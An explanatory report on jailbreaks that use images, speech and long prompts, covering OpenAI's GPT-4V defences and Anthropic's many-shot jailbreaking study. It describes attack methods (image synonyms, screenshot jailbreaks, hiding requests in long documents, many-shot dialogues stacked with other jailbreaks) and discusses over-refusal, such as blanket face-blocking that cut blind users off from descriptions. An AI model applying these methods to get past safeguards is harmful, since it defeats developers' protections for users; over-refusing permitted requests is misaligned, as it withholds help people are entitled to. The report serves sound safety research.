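# How AI developers responded to jailbreaks that use images, speech and long prompts

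## How images, speech and long prompts get past safety training

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to do what its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. Early jailbreaks of chatbots such as ChatGPT were typed text. From 2023 onwards, developers released multimodal models, which take in or produce images, speech or video as well as text. The context window, the most input a model can take into account at once, also grew. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts it at about 4,000 tokens (word fragments, here about the length of a long essay) at the start of 2023 and at a million or more in some models a year later. Both changes were useful but gave users new ways around the refusals. Developers responded with red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail before others do), extra safety data, filters, limits on generated images, removal of training data and,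 in one case in 2026, the withdrawal of a model. Each response can be judged by whether it stopped only the attack that prompted it or also worked against new ones.

### Safety training

A language model acquires its abilities in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which reports safety tests and safeguards for the company's first GPT-4 model with image input, describes both. The model first learned from a large body of text and images to predict the next word in a document. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback to adjust it towards answers that human trainers preferred.

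Safety training happens in the second stage. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes three steps. Developers first collect prompts that try to draw out harmful answers, pair them with safe answers, and train the model to imitate those answers. Next, they train a separate reward model to score answers for safety, and use its scores to train the main model further on harder prompts. Finally, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible before each prompt, collect the safer answers that result, and train the model to give those answers without the instruction.

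Safety training can easily make a model refuse too much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its next generation of models, points out that a model that always refuses is perfectly safe but useless. Meta therefore tracked how often the model broke its safety policy and how often it refused harmless prompts. It also added borderline examples to the training data, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend, which sounds bad but deserves an answer. The model learns a boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, and it learns that boundary best for prompts similar to its training examples.

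Most safety training examples are short and typed. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, note that the usual safety tests also consist of a single query of at most a few hundred words. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in a different paper also titled *LongSafety*, tested whether short training examples are enough. Training on equal parts standard short safety data and general long-document data improved safety on long prompts only a little. They then removed the long documents from their own safety examples, which average 40,900 tokens, and kept the questions and answers. Training on this shortened set worked less well than training on the full one, so the length of the examples mattered as well as their subject. However, their test was multiple-choice, and Lu and colleagues object that this format cannot fully assess what a model would write.

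### Three reasons new inputs escape it

A model trained to refuse a harmful request may still comply when the request arrives in a form that safety training rarely included. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called this "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining uses much more data than safety training, and more varied data, so a model can learn to follow requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. Even a change of language can be enough to get past safety training. Meta found that safety learned in English did not readily transfer to Llama 3's other languages.

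In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), three reasoning models received written safety guidance and then 100 harmful requests, either as text or inside an image. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtained the harmful answer, rose from 0% with text to 51.5% with images for LLaVA-CoT, from 2% to 21% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision. R1-OneVision's high rate with text suggests that much of its weakness did not depend on images. The image may not need to contain the request. According to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), attaching an image reader to a safety-trained text model can weaken its refusals so much that a blank image is enough to undo them.

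Long documents have a similar effect. Lu and colleagues gave 16 models from 2024 and earlier the same risky requests with and without a related document, which averaged 5,424 words. GPT-4o answered safely 73.7% of the time without the document and 40.4% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 94.0% to 76.8%. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because the researchers ran each long item twice, with the request before the document and after it, and counted the item as safe only if both answers were safe.

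Speech is a partial exception. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared matched text and audio and found that leading speech models refuse harmful requests about as often in either. A new kind of input therefore does not necessarily weaken refusals, at least when the words alone make the request harmful.

A second difficulty is that an image and a text can each be harmless alone but dangerous together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) gives the example of a user who sends a photograph of the ground seen from a rooftop, with a text about encouraging the exploration of new worlds. The user may be thinking of jumping, and a cheerful answer could do real harm. On such pairs, 13 of 15 models gave safe answers less than half the time.

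More recent models have the same problem. In a pilot test reported by Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 98.3% of answers were safe when the danger was in the text and 53.3% when it was in the image. The researchers then read 200 failures of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to overlook the dangerous object. In the other 63%, it took account of the object but answered without any concern for safety, so better image recognition alone would not fix most of the failures. The researchers also computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful text that it refused and on risky image requests that it answered. Adding this difference to the activations on the image requests made the model more likely to refuse them, which suggests that it was able to refuse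 but the images did not trigger the refusal.

In speech, a request that is safe for an adult can be unsafe when the voice is a child's, as when a child asks how to change a ceiling light bulb. Wang and colleagues found that the strongest speech models can usually recognize a child's voice when asked directly, and respond properly when text states that the speaker is a child. But when they have only the voice to go on, they often answer as they would answer an adult.

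Long prompts create a third problem through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, with no further training. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. With only a handful of dialogues, the model usually still refuses. Anthropic tested up to 256 and found that, past a certain number, harmful answers became more likely as the number of dialogues rose. This weakness is harder to train away than a weakness to unfamiliar formats, because the attack uses the same ability that makes long prompts useful.

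### Where a developer can intervene

Suppose a developer has forbidden its model to share a certain plum cake recipe. A user writes a question asking for the recipe on a card, photographs the card, and uploads the photo with a typed message asking the model to answer the question written on it. The developer could stop this at six points.

Developers can intervene earliest by filtering the pretraining data. A model cannot recite harmful information it never learned, whether the request comes as an image, speech or a long prompt. Meta took a similar approach with Llama 3, filtering out websites likely to contain personal information. Filters can miss harmful material, though, and a model may still work out a usable answer from what it knows about related subjects.

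The next stage is safety training, where the developer can add photographs of written requests to the examples of what to refuse. This works for the card if the new examples resemble it closely enough. The developer has to test how well the training carries over to drawings or video.

Once the model is in use, a classifier, which is a separate model that judges inputs, outputs or both, can block the answer. If the classifier reads only the typed message, which is harmless, it lets the card through. For GPT-4V, OpenAI addressed this by running images through a text-recognition tool and scoring the words it found. It also tested the model's defences on screenshots of written requests. Text recognition would catch the card but would probably miss a picture of the finished cake with the question "How do I make this?", because the picture contains no text. The commercial filters around GPT-4V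 and Gemini rated about 95% of the inputs in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* as safe. Each part of those inputs is safe by design, so the filters were right about the parts, but they did not assess them in combination.

Long prompts also weaken input filters. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short unsafe passages in harmless encyclopedia text and tested 15 filters, counting strict and loose settings separately. As the text grew from roughly 250 to 32,000 words, the share of unsafe passages caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. The drop was only about 18 points when the researchers filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, so most of the decline came from dilution. Results varied widely between filters. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B lost 15 points, while ShieldGemma-9B went from catching 41% to catching nothing.

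The fourth place to catch a harmful request is the model's own reasoning. A model that reasons before answering can transcribe the text in an image, recognise that the request is harmful, and decline. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) found that every model tested did better when it reasoned explicitly about safety. Reasoning is not dependable by itself, though. LLaVA-CoT, a reasoning model, complied with about half of the harmful requests in images even when it was given safety guidance.

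A large advantage of checking the output is that a filter can look for plums, flour and an oven temperature, which the answer contains however the request came in. This works less well when the answer looks innocent on its own, like the encouragement to explore new worlds. The developer then needs an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that produced it. The user might also ask for the recipe as a picture. *UniSAFE* (2026) measured an average attack success rate for GPT-5 of 8.1% on tasks with text output and 32.97% on tasks with image output, so a developer cannot assume that safeguards for written answers also cover images.

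The last step is reviewing accounts. OpenAI used its existing moderation classifiers on GPT-4V's text inputs and outputs to find violations after the fact. By then the user already has the harmful answer, but the developer can ban them and learn what the attack looked like. None of this is possible when people download a model and run it on their own machines, where they can also leave off the filters.

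### Counting successes and mistakes

Suppose a tester tries each of 20 forbidden requests ten times, and 30 of the 200 attempts obtain the harmful answer. The attack success rate is 30/200, or 15%. If those 30 successes fall on 12 of the 20 requests, a tester who counts a request as successful when any of its ten tries succeeds will report 12/20, or 60%, for the same model and the same answers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons make this mistake. Two success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same quantity, but tests differ in the number of tries, the choice of prompts and the judge that decides what counts as success. Retries also matter in practice. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, someone who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once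 (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

The opposite mistake is the false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. At a million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.5% means about 5,000 harmless requests are blocked daily. Suppose that 100 of the million requests are real attacks and the filter stops 95 of them. Then fewer than 2% of the day's blocks are correct, and anyone reviewing them will spend nearly all their time on harmless requests.

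Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, but their first version refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the successor system, says the first version was hard to deploy because of that refusal rate and a 23% increase in computing.

### Telling a targeted fix from a general defence

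A low attack success rate says little until one knows which attacks went into it. Four questions help, and the plum cake can stand in for each:

- (a) Does the response hold against rewordings of the same attack, such as a card with different phrasing?
- (b) Does it hold against attacks through another kind of input, such as a spoken request for the recipe?
- (c) Does it hold for other kinds of harm, say a forbidden knitting pattern?
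- (d) Does it hold against attackers who know the defence and adapt, for instance by drawing the ingredients once they learn that the developer reads text in images?

A targeted fix stops the attack that prompted it, but there is no evidence that it stops others. A general defence is one with evidence that it works against attacks its builders did not use. Most responses fall between the two, and a good result on one question does not answer the others.

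Rewording alone got past much early safety training. In 2023 Wei and colleagues tested new attacks on 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, the sort of prompt both companies had already trained against, and the attacks succeeded on every one. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that safety measures for one kind of input do not automatically carry over to another. Safety also varies by type of harm within a single model. In Lu and colleagues' long-document test, GPT-4o was safe on 45.3% of items about illegal activities and 26.5% of those about sensitive topics.

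Adaptive attackers are the hardest to test for, and developers often leave them out of their tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studies a related problem, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Several defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time when the attacker could see the results and revise the attack. The true gap is probably smaller, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked out as vulnerable.

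## GPT-4V in 2023: OpenAI's first defences for image inputs

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, gave early users access in March 2023, and published the model's system card on 25 September 2023, as it prepared to offer image input widely. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4V already refused harmful typed requests as reliably as the text-only model did. The remaining safety work concerned harmful requests made partly or wholly through images, and questions about the people in photographs.

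### Early users and outside experts

The largest early trial ran through Be My Eyes, an organisation that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Be My Eyes and OpenAI built Be My AI, a tool that uses GPT-4V to describe photos taken on a blind person's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers tried it between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

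Many of the problems testers reported were mistakes by the model. One tester said it had "very confidently" described an item that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes told users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking ingredients for allergens or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer at any point.

A second group, of more than a thousand alpha testers, used GPT-4V for three months. OpenAI sampled their traffic from July and August to see how often people asked it to identify someone, give medical advice or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description, including questions such as "who is this?" Because ordinary users asked GPT-4V to identify people, OpenAI could not treat such requests only as attacks.

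The concern about CAPTCHAs was realistic too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton University, got the chatbot to read one in 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Its reply included both the answer and a statement that such puzzles exist to stop automated systems. OpenAI now blocks CAPTCHA images, according to its developer guide, *Images and vision*.

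OpenAI also asked outside experts to red-team the model and reported their findings in six areas: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping and ungrounded inferences, disinformation, hateful content, and weaknesses specific to images. An ungrounded inference is a conclusion that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as a guess at a stranger's job from a photo.

Several findings were again errors. The model merged neighbouring labels in scientific diagrams into terms that do not exist, and it could confuse left and right on medical scans. When the experts uploaded state flags and asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first. It also gave instructions for making some dangerous chemicals, though OpenAI judged that errors made the instructions less useful. This protection is weak because it disappears as models become more accurate.

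The findings on hateful content come closest to a jailbreak. The model usually refused if a user named a well-known hate group, but it sometimes didn't refuse when the names or symbols were less well known. It also sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure when the user supplied a picture without a name. OpenAI added refusals for some of the obvious cases but acknowledged it had not covered them all.

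### Two tests of whether refusals carried over from text

OpenAI built two tests by changing the form of material it already had for text. This is a sensible design because the request stays the same. If the model refuses it as text but answers it as an image, the image is the likely cause.

For the first test, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots. Many of these jailbreaks use convoluted reasoning to make the model ignore its training.

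For the second test, OpenAI started with the questions it had used to check GPT-4 on subjects such as self-harm and violent or erotic content. It replaced up to two words or phrases in each question with "image synonyms", pictures that can stand in for a word. For example, "How do I bake a plum cake?" might become "How do I", a picture of an oven, "a", and a picture of the cake.

In the screenshot test, the image contains the whole request in writing, so any tool that can read the text can recover the request exactly. In the image-synonym test, pictures replace some of the words, so the model has to recognise each picture, work out which word it stands for and judge the completed sentence.

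### Training on pictures in place of words

OpenAI's first response was more safety training. It wanted the model to refuse prompts whose text and image were each harmless but harmful in combination, and it had few examples of these. OpenAI made them from its existing text-only safety data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 read each harmful text prompt and picked out the two most harmful short phrases.
2. OpenAI replaced each chosen phrase with an image from the web.
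3. People reviewed the results and removed those in which the picture no longer carried the original meaning.
4. OpenAI combined the examples with various system messages, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, so that the refusal would not depend on one particular set-up.

With this method, a company that already has thousands of harmful text prompts can convert them with little human work. In every resulting example, the model can recover the full harmful request by naming the objects in the pictures. Practice at this may not teach it to recognise the danger in the rooftop photograph in *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, which has no hidden sentence behind it. There, the model has to infer why someone would be standing at the edge.

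For ungrounded inferences, OpenAI used prompts from its red-teaming, and people reviewed them before they went into the training data. A typical example pairs a photo of a person and a question about their personality type with a one-line refusal for the model to learn.

### Reading the text out of images

OpenAI's second response was the text-recognition filter, which it ran in addition to its check on the user's typed text. The filter converted a photographed question into text that OpenAI's existing filters could handle.

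The filter works without retraining the main model, and any improvement to the text moderation also improves the image check. But it has the same weaknesses as the text moderation, including any failure to catch reworded requests. It also needs the whole request, so a question split between the image and the typed message may get through.

For explicit images, OpenAI could borrow a check that it already ran on uploads to DALL·E, its image generator.

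OpenAI later added a rule to its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, that instructions inside images have no authority by default and should be treated as information. The rule helps most when an innocent user uploads a picture in which a third party has hidden instructions. It helps less when a user uploads a screenshot and types a request to follow it, because that request can give the text in the image the user's own authority.

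### Refusing questions about people

Third, OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to identify people in photographs or to say whether two photos show the same person. It also trained the model to refuse most questions about people's sensitive traits, such as age or race, and requests for inferences that the input didn't support.

These refusals differ from the other two responses because even an undisguised question, such as "Who is this?", can lead to an answer that raises concern. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in July 2023 that the model could identify mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive but not other employees. Agarwal also warned that the model might misidentify people who are only somewhat famous. There was also a legal risk, Deccan Herald reported, because Illinois and European countries require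 companies to get people's consent before using their biometric data, which includes facial measurements.

OpenAI found that GPT-4V judged race, gender and age about equally well across groups. But it had the model refuse most questions about these sensitive traits, reasoning that a model can be equally accurate for everyone and still do unequal harm, depending on how people use it. OpenAI called its refusal of ungrounded inferences "a conservative approach" and hoped to relax it in low-risk cases.

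### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI reported several high percentages, which are easy to run together because most of them are refusal rates. They come from different tests:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 97.2% | Answers that refused requests for illicit advice, after the added training |
| 100% | Answers that refused requests for ungrounded inferences, after the added training |
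| Over 98% | Requests to identify a person that the model refused |
| 100% | Screenshots of harmful text requests that the model and a separate refusal system, working together, refused |
| 72.2%, up from 44.4% | Refusals of illicit advice in the correct style, meaning short and concise |
| 50%, up from 7.5% | Refusals of ungrounded inferences in the correct style |

Only the first 100% describes the model alone. OpenAI aimed to refuse every screenshot, and it reached that target only by combining the model's training with the refusal system around it. A company that built a product on the model without that system could not count on the same result. OpenAI also described these screenshots as coming from a set of text refusal tests, so some or all of them may have been plain harmful requests, which are easier to refuse than jailbreaks.

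OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify celebrities, members of Congress and employees from photographs. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 0%, so the few answers it gave did not name the right person.

The style scores are much lower but matter less for safety, because a long refusal that includes a lecture still withholds the harmful answer. Such refusals are worse for the user, though, and half of the model's refusals of ungrounded inferences still failed the style test at launch.

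OpenAI gave no matching figure for false positives. It described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect", and blind users had by then already experienced how broad those refusals could be.

### The cost to blind users

Jonathan Mosen, a blind employment agency executive in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. He used the tool to tell the shampoo from the shower gel in a hotel bathroom and to ask follow-up questions about photos on social media. Around July 2023 the app stopped describing faces, and he got a message that they had been obscured for privacy. Deccan Herald reported that Mosen felt he should have the same information as a sighted person. Some users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had access to the same technology, got a similar message about a "privacy blur".

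In September the app went from blurring faces to rejecting any image that contained one, according to David Redmond, a blind user in Ireland. A family photo or a picture of a friend by a lake now produced no description. Users in Facebook groups were furious, and many blamed Be My Eyes.

Be My Eyes sided with them in its 18 September statement, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It distinguished describing a face from identifying a person, which it agreed raised hard legal questions. Without descriptions, blind people could not check their own appearance or follow family photos. Be My Eyes warned that a full solution might not come soon. According to Redmond, the descriptions returned the next day, and the chief executive of Be My Eyes would confirm only that they were working.

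In the system card, published a week after the statement, OpenAI made the same distinction and said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people's features without naming them. This rule is harder to enforce than a block on faces. A filter can detect a face and reject the image, but a model has to describe the face and leave out the name, even when it recognises the person. There was a real risk that the model would fail to do this, since Redmond reported that the app had once given him someone's name without his asking.

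Redmond compared the dispute to taking a guide dog in a taxi, where society long ago decided that the passenger's need outweighs the driver's objection to the dog. It has not decided whether a blind person's wish for a description outweighs a stranger's wish to keep software from analysing their face, so for now the developer decides. Bendel (2024) tested Be My AI and found that it gave users new independence but left them dependent on the provider's morality, because the provider can withhold certain descriptions.

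### OpenAI's rules on people in images since then

In 2023, OpenAI left open whether a model should be allowed to identify public figures, such as the mathematician Alan Turing, from a picture. In 2025 it told the news site TechCrunch that its safeguards were meant to stop models from identifying "private individuals in images", wording that leaves more room for identifying public figures. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes the statement. The system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from the same year, is stricter. OpenAI still describes training them to refuse to identify a person from an image, with no exception for public figures.

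Under the privacy rule in the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's models must not give out private or sensitive information about anyone, even if it is available online. They may give information about public figures if it is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The examples concern phone numbers and addresses, and the rule does not mention photographs.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid users from building face-recognition databases without people's consent, identifying people remotely in public spaces in real time, and inferring sensitive attributes about individuals. They also forbid inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Several of these bans match European law, which OpenAI summarises for customers in *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements*.

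In 2023 OpenAI was fairly relaxed about the model's ability to work out where someone took a photo, because it could usually get no further than the city. As with the chemistry answers, part of the protection came from the model's limited ability. By June 2025 PetaPixel was warning, after a report in Vox, that AI had made it very easy to stalk someone from their social media photos.

### An independent test of text and image attacks

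OpenAI's figures come from its own tests, but Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) provided an outside check in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They collected 1,445 harmful questions from earlier test sets, covering 11 safety policies, and tried 32 known jailbreak methods on 11 models. Twenty-nine of the methods used text and three used images. They tested the text attacks on a text-only version of GPT-4 and the image attacks on GPT-4V. (The paper's description of the set-up swaps the two names, but its results and list of models show which is correct.) They used Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, to judge whether each answer was harmful.

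The most successful image attack on GPT-4V worked on 0.07% of questions, or about one in 1,445, while the most successful text attack on GPT-4 worked on 5.06%. The same image attack worked on 14.5% of questions with Qwen-VL-Chat, the most resistant of the open multimodal models, and 36% with MiniGPT4-7B.

These results show that GPT-4V was much harder to jailbreak than open models at the time. They are weaker evidence that images were safer than text. The researchers tested 29 text methods and only three image methods, so they were more likely to find a strong attack among the text methods. Two of the image methods also left the harmful question in the typed message and added noise to the picture. The researchers computed this noise on MiniGPT4-7B and hoped it would also work on GPT-4V. GPT-4V could refuse these prompts by reading the typed question, which is how Chen and colleagues explain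 the result.

Only the third method, FigStep, moved the harmful question into the image. It wrote the question out as text, which OpenAI had prepared for with screenshots and text recognition. GPT-4V's near-perfect score on FigStep therefore supports OpenAI's own result on screenshots, but it does not show whether the model or a filter refused the questions. None of the three methods replaced words with pictures.

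The results also depend on how the answers are scored. Chen and colleagues used a second method, which counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases. FigStep's success rate on GPT-4V rose to 8.7%, but the rate was 9.1% with no attack at all, so the attack still made no difference. One text attack on GPT-4 succeeded 97.2% of the time by the phrase check and 0% according to Llama Guard. The phrase check's figures are too high because an answer can avoid refusing without being harmful. Llama Guard's may be too low, particularly for attacks that make the model answer in code, which a classifier may not be able to read.

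The test provides little evidence on the refusals about people, because only eight of its 1,445 questions concerned violations of privacy. Another 613 concerned criminal planning.

### How far each defence reached

The refusals about people cover a single subject, so they were never meant to apply to other kinds of harm. They held up well against direct questions but less well against people who tried to get round them. In OpenAI's later tests, o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored a perfect 1 on plain requests to identify someone and 0.77 on adversarial ones, while o3 scored 0.95 on the adversarial set.

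Extracting the text from an image and passing it to text moderation works against rewordings about as well as that moderation does, and covers the same kinds of harm. It does not work for other kinds of input because it covers only images that contain text, so an attacker who knows about it can use a picture with no writing. It is a targeted fix but a useful one, since a screenshot of text is among the easiest attacks to make.

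Picture-for-word training is meant to cover a wider range of attacks. It does not depend on writing in the image, and a model that has learned to combine a pictured object with a sentence could do the same with objects it never saw in safety training. The 97.2% refusal rate is consistent with this but does not prove it. OpenAI used image synonyms both to make its training data and to convert its text-only safety tests, so a high score shows only that the model can handle new examples of a familiar pattern. The converted training data also covered only illicit behaviour, and neither OpenAI nor Chen and colleagues reported a test against attackers who knew about the training and adapted to it.

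## Many-shot jailbreaking in 2024: Anthropic's attempts to fix it

A many-shot jailbreak puts a long run of invented dialogues before a harmful request. The request stays in plain text, whereas the image attacks on GPT-4V hid some or all of it in a picture. Anthropic published its study of the method on 2 April 2024, after finding that it worked on its own Claude 2.0 and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Anthropic tried several fixes. Fine-tuning only forced attackers to write longer prompts, but adding a short warning to the prompt worked much better.

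### How well the attack worked

Anthropic ran its main test on Claude 2.0, with harmful requests in four categories. A model without safety training wrote the invented dialogues. The table gives the share of requests that obtained a harmful answer:

| Invented dialogues | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
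| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still climbing at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. The dialogues did not have to match the subject of the request, as long as they covered a range of subjects.

A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 dialogues in the prompt, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier method in the comparison got harmful answers to 2%. In a simpler test of yes-or-no questions about psychopathic attitudes, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B gave the undesirable answer almost every time once the prompt contained about 128 dialogues.

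The basic attack required API access, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented past turns into a conversation.

### The warning to competitors

Before publishing, Anthropic held a meeting with many other language model developers, where it presented the attack and its results on defences. It also shared the details confidentially with academic researchers.

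Anthropic then made the attack public and gave four reasons. It wanted other researchers to help find a fix, and it hoped developers would get used to telling each other about such weaknesses. The attack was also simple, and researchers had described short versions of it, so others would probably find it soon if they hadn't already. Finally, Anthropic judged that models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, which made it a good time to work on the problem.

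The attack's simplicity is probably the best of these reasons, because secrecy protects little when others can easily discover the same attack. There is also some evidence that publication helped. Within four months, Meta had built a test based on the same pattern and reported a fix for its Llama 3 models.

### The scaling law

Anthropic wanted to predict how long a prompt an attacker would need, even when the attack still nearly always fails. Success rates are a poor guide in those cases. In the deception category, for example, the rate was 0.39% with either one or four dialogues.

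Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer, and took its negative logarithm. A probability of 1% gives 4.6, a probability of 50% gives 0.69, and certainty gives 0, so a lower number means a more effective attack. The average over many requests followed a power law:

average of −log P = C × n<sup>−α</sup> + K

- P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer.
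- n is the number of invented dialogues in the prompt.
- C sets the height of the curve. With one dialogue the formula gives C + K, so a larger C means that the model starts out more resistant.
- α (alpha) sets how quickly that resistance falls as the attacker adds dialogues. If α is 0.5, using four times as many dialogues halves the first term.
- K is a floor, the resistance that would remain however long the prompt became.

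If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. C sets how high the line starts and α sets how steeply it falls, so Anthropic calls them the intercept and the slope. A defence that raises only C forces the attacker to write a longer prompt. A lasting defence has to bring α close to zero or raise K.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, the attack tended to become effective more quickly on larger models as dialogues were added, so attackers needed fewer dialogues to jailbreak them. This is worrying because larger models can usually give more dangerous help.

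### Why ordinary learning from examples follows the same law

Users often put worked examples in a prompt for good reasons, such as showing a model how to format a table. Anthropic gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six harmless tests of trivia, logic and common sense. The negative log-probability of the right answers also fell as a power law.

A simplified model in the paper shows how this could happen. Suppose a prompt lists "lemon: yellow" and "grass: green" and ends with "plum:". The network condenses each example into a vector (a list of numbers). One component averages the vectors, and the rest of the network uses the average to answer.

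With only a few examples, the average depends heavily on which ones are in the prompt. As with any average of random samples, its typical distance from the long-run average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out over many prompts, leaving an effect of the squared distance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The chance of the expected answer therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an α of 1.

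The argument applies equally to harmless and harmful examples. But it is only a sketch. It predicts a single value of α, whereas the measured slopes varied with model size, and Anthropic did not test whether real models work this way.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tracked internal activations on one harmful request as they added harmful dialogues before it. With one dialogue, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. The activations shifted a little further with each increase, and with 16 dialogues they resembled those for harmless requests. Chen and colleagues argue that the dialogues act like a temporary round of fine-tuning on harmful answers. Their mathematical argument is an approximation that holds only for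 small changes, but the steady shift suggests that each dialogue adds a little to the effect.

### A shorter context window

Making the context window too short for the attack would be the simplest complete fix, but Anthropic rejected this because users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

The limit on the context window would also have to be very low. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) made Llama-3.1-8B insult the user in nearly every answer with only 48 dialogues, in a prompt of at most 8,192 tokens. A window short enough to prevent that would be little longer than the ones models had at the start of 2023.

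### Fine-tuning

Anthropic first checked whether more of its ordinary training would help. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning both raised C, which measures how hard the attack is at the start, but neither reduced α, which measures how quickly the attack improves as examples are added.

Anthropic then trained directly against the attack. It built prompts with up to ten dialogues, in every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers, and paired each prompt with a good final answer. It tested the resulting model on attacks with up to 30 dialogues. C rose again and α hardly changed. After enough of this training, bad examples in the prompt still made bad answers more likely, but good examples no longer made good answers more likely, presumably because the model already gave them without examples.

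Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. Varying the share of these attacks in the safety training, up to half of all the prompts, made no real difference. K did not change much in any of the experiments. Anthropic concluded that fine-tuning had "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

How long a delay is that? Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers, leaving out K. Suppose an attacker needs 50 dialogues, α is 0.5, and fine-tuning multiplies C by 4. To get back to the same probability of success, the attacker needs a new number of dialogues, m, for which:

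4C × m<sup>−0.5</sup> = C × 50<sup>−0.5</sup>

This gives √(m/50) = 4, so m is 16 × 50, or 800 dialogues. At 300 tokens each, the prompt grows from 15,000 tokens to 240,000.

A program can write that much text, and it fits easily into a window of a million tokens. Windows grew about 250-fold in a little over a year, while the fine-tuning in the example made the required prompt only 16 times longer. To keep up, fine-tuning would have had to multiply C by about 16 instead of 4.

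Multiplying C by 4 multiplies the number of dialogues an attacker needs by 4<sup>1/α</sup>, so the outcome is very sensitive to α. The attacker needs 256 times as many dialogues if α is 0.25, which would roughly cancel the growth in context windows, but only four times as many if α is 1. The same fine-tuning therefore delays attackers for less time on larger models, if their slopes are steeper.

Anthropic accepted that raising C might be enough for a model with a fixed context window. But attackers can lower C again by combining the dialogues with another jailbreak. When Anthropic added one well-known text jailbreak, the attack worked better than the dialogues alone at every length it tested.

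### Warnings and refusals added to the prompt

A developer can also change the prompt before the model reads it. Anthropic tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and attacks that contained 8 to 205 dialogues.

In one version of the defence, Anthropic put 20 examples of refused requests before the user's prompt. This cut the success rate of the longest attack only from 61% to 54%. More examples might have helped, but Anthropic considered a defence impractical if it had to grow with the attack.

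In the other version, Anthropic put one warning before the prompt and another after it. The warnings told the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%, and it stayed low for shorter attacks too.

For these figures, the paper's main text mentions only deception requests, but its appendix describes questions from all four categories. The appendix is probably right, because in the main experiment prompts with 205 dialogues succeeded on 73% of the deception requests and an average of 59% across the four categories, and the 59% average is much closer to 61%.

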